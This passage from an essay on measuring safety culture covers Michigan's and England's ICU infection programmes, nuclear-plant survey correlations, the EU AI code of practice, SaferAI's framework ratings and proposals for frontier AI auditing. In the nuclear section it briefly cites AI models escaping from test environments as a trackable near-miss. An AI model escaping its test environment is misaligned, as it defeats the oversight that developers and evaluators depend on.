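The study had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme, mostly because they had started straight away. The fall was at least as large in the 53 units with continuous data, so the missing figures probably don't explain it. In a later trial elsewhere, which randomised which hospitals started first, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend (cited in Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013, *Explaining Matching Michigan*).

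Culture's contribution is harder to determine. Units began with a programme meant to improve teamwork and attitudes to safety, then worked on infections. Staff filled in the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire at the start and again later, and average scores improved. But the same units also got the cart, the checklist and the monthly figures, and Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately. The fall in infections could also have raised the survey scores, since nurses who have just watched a serious problem nearly disappear have good reason to think better of their unit.

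Some of the changes didn't require new beliefs. Nurses can't use an antiseptic their hospital hasn't bought, however good their attitude to safety. When Keystone began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included the antiseptic chlorhexidine in the central-line kits used in their intensive care units. The organisers wrote to the chief executives and asked them to stock it. Six weeks later, 43 hospitals had it on their central-line carts.

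### The English attempt to match it

England tried to repeat the result between April 2009 and March 2011 through Matching Michigan, a programme for more than 200 intensive care units. The units joined in four groups, one after another, so researchers could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting to join.

By the end, adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly Michigan's final rate. Infections had fallen by about 60 per cent over the two years. But rates had fallen just as quickly in the groups still waiting to join, and each new group started with a rate close to the one the previous group had reached after joining. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same speed. Nobody could therefore say with confidence that the programme had added anything. If England had started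 every unit at once, there would have been no waiting groups for comparison, and the organisers would probably have credited the programme with the fall.

Dixon-Woods and her colleagues tried to find out why. They spent around 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. In one unit, staff said the programme had transformed their work. In five it had strengthened efforts they were already making, and in the other 11 it had changed little.

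One explanation is that English hospitals had already adopted many of the precautions. The health department had been promoting nearly the same ones since 2007, and the only difference one consultant could see from his unit's existing practice was wearing a hat. In another unit, somebody had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". The first group's starting rate was 3.7, less than half Michigan's.

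The way the programme was organised also mattered. Michigan's units had worked together under respected doctors and their own hospital association. The English programme had most of the same components, but a government agency ran it. Many staff took it for another order from above and feared that officials would use their figures to shame them. Units hardly met after the initial training, so they never formed the kind of community that seems to have helped in Michigan.

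The culture work suffered most. Staff often did not understand what it required, and only 3 of the 17 units gave out the safety survey. Only two units consistently used the checklist while inserting a line, as its designers had intended. A junior doctor described senior colleagues who wore no protection beyond gloves when putting lines in and expected their juniors to do the same. The doctor said the consultant could make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected.

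In the unit that changed most, a consultant asked a senior nurse to watch him insert lines and to interrupt him in front of the junior doctors if he did anything wrong, so they could see that the rule applied to everyone. The unit had also discovered that its infection rate was far higher than anyone had thought, and the shock helped him.

Some other units dismissed a high rate as bad data, much as a manager could blame the test software for Ana's result. Others took a low rate as proof that they need not change, although their counts were not always accurate enough to show that. In Michigan, the organisers had asked for counts from infection-control staff independent of the units, whereas English units decided for themselves how to collect them. A unit that looks less carefully will find fewer infections, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a later account of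 national monitoring, notes that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported them. A senior nurse said that when hospital executives pressed one unit for its missing numbers, staff went back to "just tick boxing" and lost interest in how people inserted the lines.

The researchers in this study saw each unit only briefly and could not verify the infection rates it reported. One of them had been the programme's senior clinical adviser, though the team still reported disappointing results. The groups waiting to join the programme knew what was coming and may have started early, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Even so, the study gives strong reason not to credit a safety programme with an improvement just because the two happened together. It also weakens the case that better culture is necessary for better results, because many English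 units reached low infection rates while ignoring most of the culture work.

### Nuclear plants and the limits of correlation

Safety is harder to measure at nuclear plants because serious accidents are so rare. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The acid had not yet broken through, so a count of accidents would have missed the damage.

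Researchers compare safety culture survey scores with signs of trouble less serious than accidents. Morrow, Koves and Barnes published the best-known American study in 2014. They used a survey of staff at more than 60 nuclear sites, nearly all of those then operating in the country, and compared each site's average score with measures of its performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and problems found by the regulator. Sites where staff rated the safety culture more highly generally performed better, but the correlations were modest and did not hold for every measure.

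Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. If survey scores and shutdowns had a modest correlation of −0.3, to take an invented figure, the scores would account for 9 per cent of the differences in shutdowns between sites. Equipment, age, luck and everything else would account for the other 91 per cent. With about 60 sites, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.25, positive or negative, before researchers can be reasonably confident that it isn't chance. If they test 20 performance measures, one will probably reach that level by luck.

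Even a solid correlation would not show that culture had caused the better performance. Staff at a plant that has just had three shutdowns and a critical inspection may rate its culture lower as a result. Good funding may give a plant both reliable pumps and contented employees, and a competent site director could improve the survey scores and the maintenance separately. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to survey the same plants repeatedly and see whether changes in culture came before changes in performance. Better still, they could improve the culture at some plants first, as the English hospitals did with their infection programme.

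The study is still useful. It covered almost a whole industry, so its results do not depend on a few plants that volunteered because their managers were proud of them. The results suggest that staff answers contain some information about how well a plant runs. That would justify investigating a plant with unusually bad scores, but not assuming that one with good scores is safe. The researchers worked for the American nuclear regulator and the industry's own institute, which gave them access to the data but also some interest in finding that the surveys they used were informative.

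AI companies also can't rely on counting catastrophes, since nobody wants to wait for them to happen. They could instead compare survey scores with smaller events that do occur, such as models escaping from test environments or reviewers dismissing correct warnings. The handful of leading developers is far too few for a study across companies, but a large developer could compare its own teams if it kept records of these events.

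### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, deals with safety culture directly. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define who oversees the severe risks from their models, who is responsible for managing those risks, who supports and monitors the people managing them, and who provides assurance. This division of responsibilities is similar to the banks' three lines of defence.

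They also agree to give these people suitable resources, meaning staff, money, computing power and access to information. Including information is valuable because it was what Google's relocated testers most feared losing.

Signatories to the code promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples of what would indicate one include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, people being able to challenge decisions, and risk assessors being independent enough to work without bias. Other signs are that employees use the internal reporting channels, managers act on the reports, and nobody suffers retaliation. An anonymous survey could also provide evidence if it finds that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.

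These are sensible questions, but a company should report the answers separately. Suppose an AI company's results match Boeing's in 2016, when 97 per cent of staff knew how to report pressure and 29 per cent were afraid to do so. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the AI company's staff say they understand its safety framework. Averaging 97, 90 and the 71 per cent who were not afraid gives 86, which looks respectable but hides the 29 per cent who were, the one figure that should cause alarm.

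The survey is also only an example of good practice, so a company can argue that it has a healthy culture without having run one. The code sets no minimum response rate or pass mark, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether people on one team are frightened even though the company's average score is good. A developer that runs such surveys could easily answer much of this criticism by publishing the questions, the response rate and how much scores vary between its larger teams.

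### Scoring culture from documents

Without access to staff, outside raters have to rely on what companies write. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on risk culture, among many other things. A company could score well by promising to build a strong risk culture or by describing parts of one, such as training and safety drills. NVIDIA came first with 75 per cent, for interviewing its engineering teams about early signs of risk, holding regular drills and considering risk in daily work. Anthropic got 50 per cent for compulsory information security training. Eight of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less.

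xAI also got 50 per cent, because it had said it might survey employees. But that survey would ask for their views on important future developments in AI. An engineer could forecast the next five years in great detail without ever mentioning that she was afraid of her manager. The same company scored 75 per cent on "speak-up culture" for promising to protect people who report breaches of its framework. Former employees have given a very different picture of what it was like to disagree at xAI. Their accounts may be unfair, but a rating based on the framework would have been the same whether they were true or false.

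OpenAI scored only 25 per cent on the same measure. It had a policy on whistleblowers, but its framework lacked a promise not to retaliate against them. That is a fair criticism of the document, but it does not show that OpenAI staff were more afraid to speak up than xAI staff, because nobody had asked either group.

SaferAI acknowledges that a company's documents can differ from its practice. It also warns that it checks whether a framework mentions a process, not how good the process is. It argues that companies ought to make detailed commitments in public, so a poor document is a fault in itself. That is reasonable if readers take the score as a measure of commitments, but the label "risk culture" encourages them to take it as a measure of something else.

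Such scores are also very easy to improve. A company that scored 10 per cent might rise to NVIDIA's level just by adding a paragraph that promises annual drills, risk training and interviews with engineers. The rating would have done some good if the company then held the drills, but otherwise the next rating would be misleading, because the company would look as though it had changed.

### Sending auditors to ask

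In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, including how they make decisions about safety, and not just their models. The auditors would see confidential records, interview staff and choose their own criteria instead of relying on the company's, with safeguards against gaming. An auditor could, for example, read a company's promise of anonymous reporting and then ask twenty testers whether they would use it.

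The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues suggest as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors would have more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

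Interviews have an advantage over questionnaires because an auditor who hears that "it depends on the launch" can ask which launch. But company lawyers may brief interviewees first, as Boeing's did with some of the people interviewed about the company. If management chooses the interviewees, auditors will hear from contented staff, so they need a staff list and the right to choose from it. It is probably best to survey everyone first and then interview people in the teams with low scores, wide disagreement or few replies.

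Brundage and colleagues want continuous automatic checks on things that change quickly, such as how a model behaves, and occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, in which they include safety culture. Safety culture may change slowly at a nuclear plant, where many people stay for decades, but it can change quickly at AI companies. Whole safety teams there have changed managers or disappeared within weeks, and a single dismissal can change what everyone else is prepared to say. Brundage and colleagues also want new releases and serious incidents to trigger extra reviews. It would make sense for reorganisations of safety staff to trigger them too, since the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked for something similar after the Texas City refinery explosion.

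Another difficulty is that when a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to soften its criticism of the culture of the executives who sign the contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that now assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the practical problems well but would also benefit if the industry adopted their plan.

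The plan is detailed but has not yet been carried out, and it offers no evidence that audits of safety culture prevent accidents. The nearest evidence comes from other industries and is mixed. The expert panel that examined Boeing in 2023 and 2024 found problems that the company had missed or played down in its own reports. NASA's outside safety advisers did not prevent the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

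### Can a company install a culture?

Some researchers object to treating safety culture as something to deploy and score. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that engineers cannot install a safety culture the way they install an operating system, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. They see culture as the product of an organisation's history and of who has power in it. It affects which actions people regard as possible or legitimate, but people still have to carry out those actions.

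Kroll and colleagues give the example of a junior pilot who overrules a senior one. A good culture makes it acceptable for her to try, but her success depends on whether the organisation has decided beforehand to accept the delay or the cost. An AI company could survey its testers, find that all of them feel free to object, and still launch on schedule whenever they do. Kroll and colleagues also discuss experiments in which researchers told one member of a group to argue against the majority. This had little effect when the others knew that the dissent was only a role, so an organisation that appoints an official critic still needs to listen to the people who actually disagree.

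The results from the English hospitals support this objection. The hospitals received the checklist, the survey and the instructions for a safety team, but little changed in most units. In the one unit that was transformed, a senior doctor publicly gave up some of his status, which the package could not have included.

The Michigan project partly answers this objection. Its organisers set out to change how people behaved in more than a hundred units, and infections fell sharply. Besides persuading staff, they changed what was on the supply cart, who could interrupt a doctor and how often staff saw their own results. Hopkins would say that these practices *were* the culture. On that view, a company that cannot install attitudes can still change routines and see whether attitudes follow. The objection is therefore stronger against a poster campaign or a training course than against a rule that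 lets a nurse stop a surgeon.

Measuring safety culture can be useful even if an organisation can't install that culture directly, just as doctors use thermometers although they can't directly set a patient's temperature. Measurement becomes dangerous when somebody starts rewarding good scores.

Suppose the invented company, which scored 88 per cent, decides to give executives a bonus if 90 per cent of staff say they could safely ask for a delay. Managers could raise the score by protecting the testers who speak up. They could also run the survey the week after pay rises, leave out contractors, soften the question, or mention to their teams how disappointing a low score would be. Most of these would be quicker than protecting testers, and none would make the next launch safer. Safety should still count towards bonuses, as BP's neglected repairs at Texas City showed. But repairs are a better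 basis for a bonus than survey answers, because an inspector can check whether somebody has mended a valve, while nobody can check whether an employee who ticks "agree" means it.

A company can make it harder to cheat on a safety culture survey by having an outsider run it, keeping the questions the same, and paying managers for fixing the problems staff report rather than for the score. It can also compare the answers with what happened. Suppose the launch records show that testers asked for a delay six times last year and got it once, and that three of those who asked have since left. The board would learn more from those records than from another survey in which 88 per cent of staff gave favourable answers.
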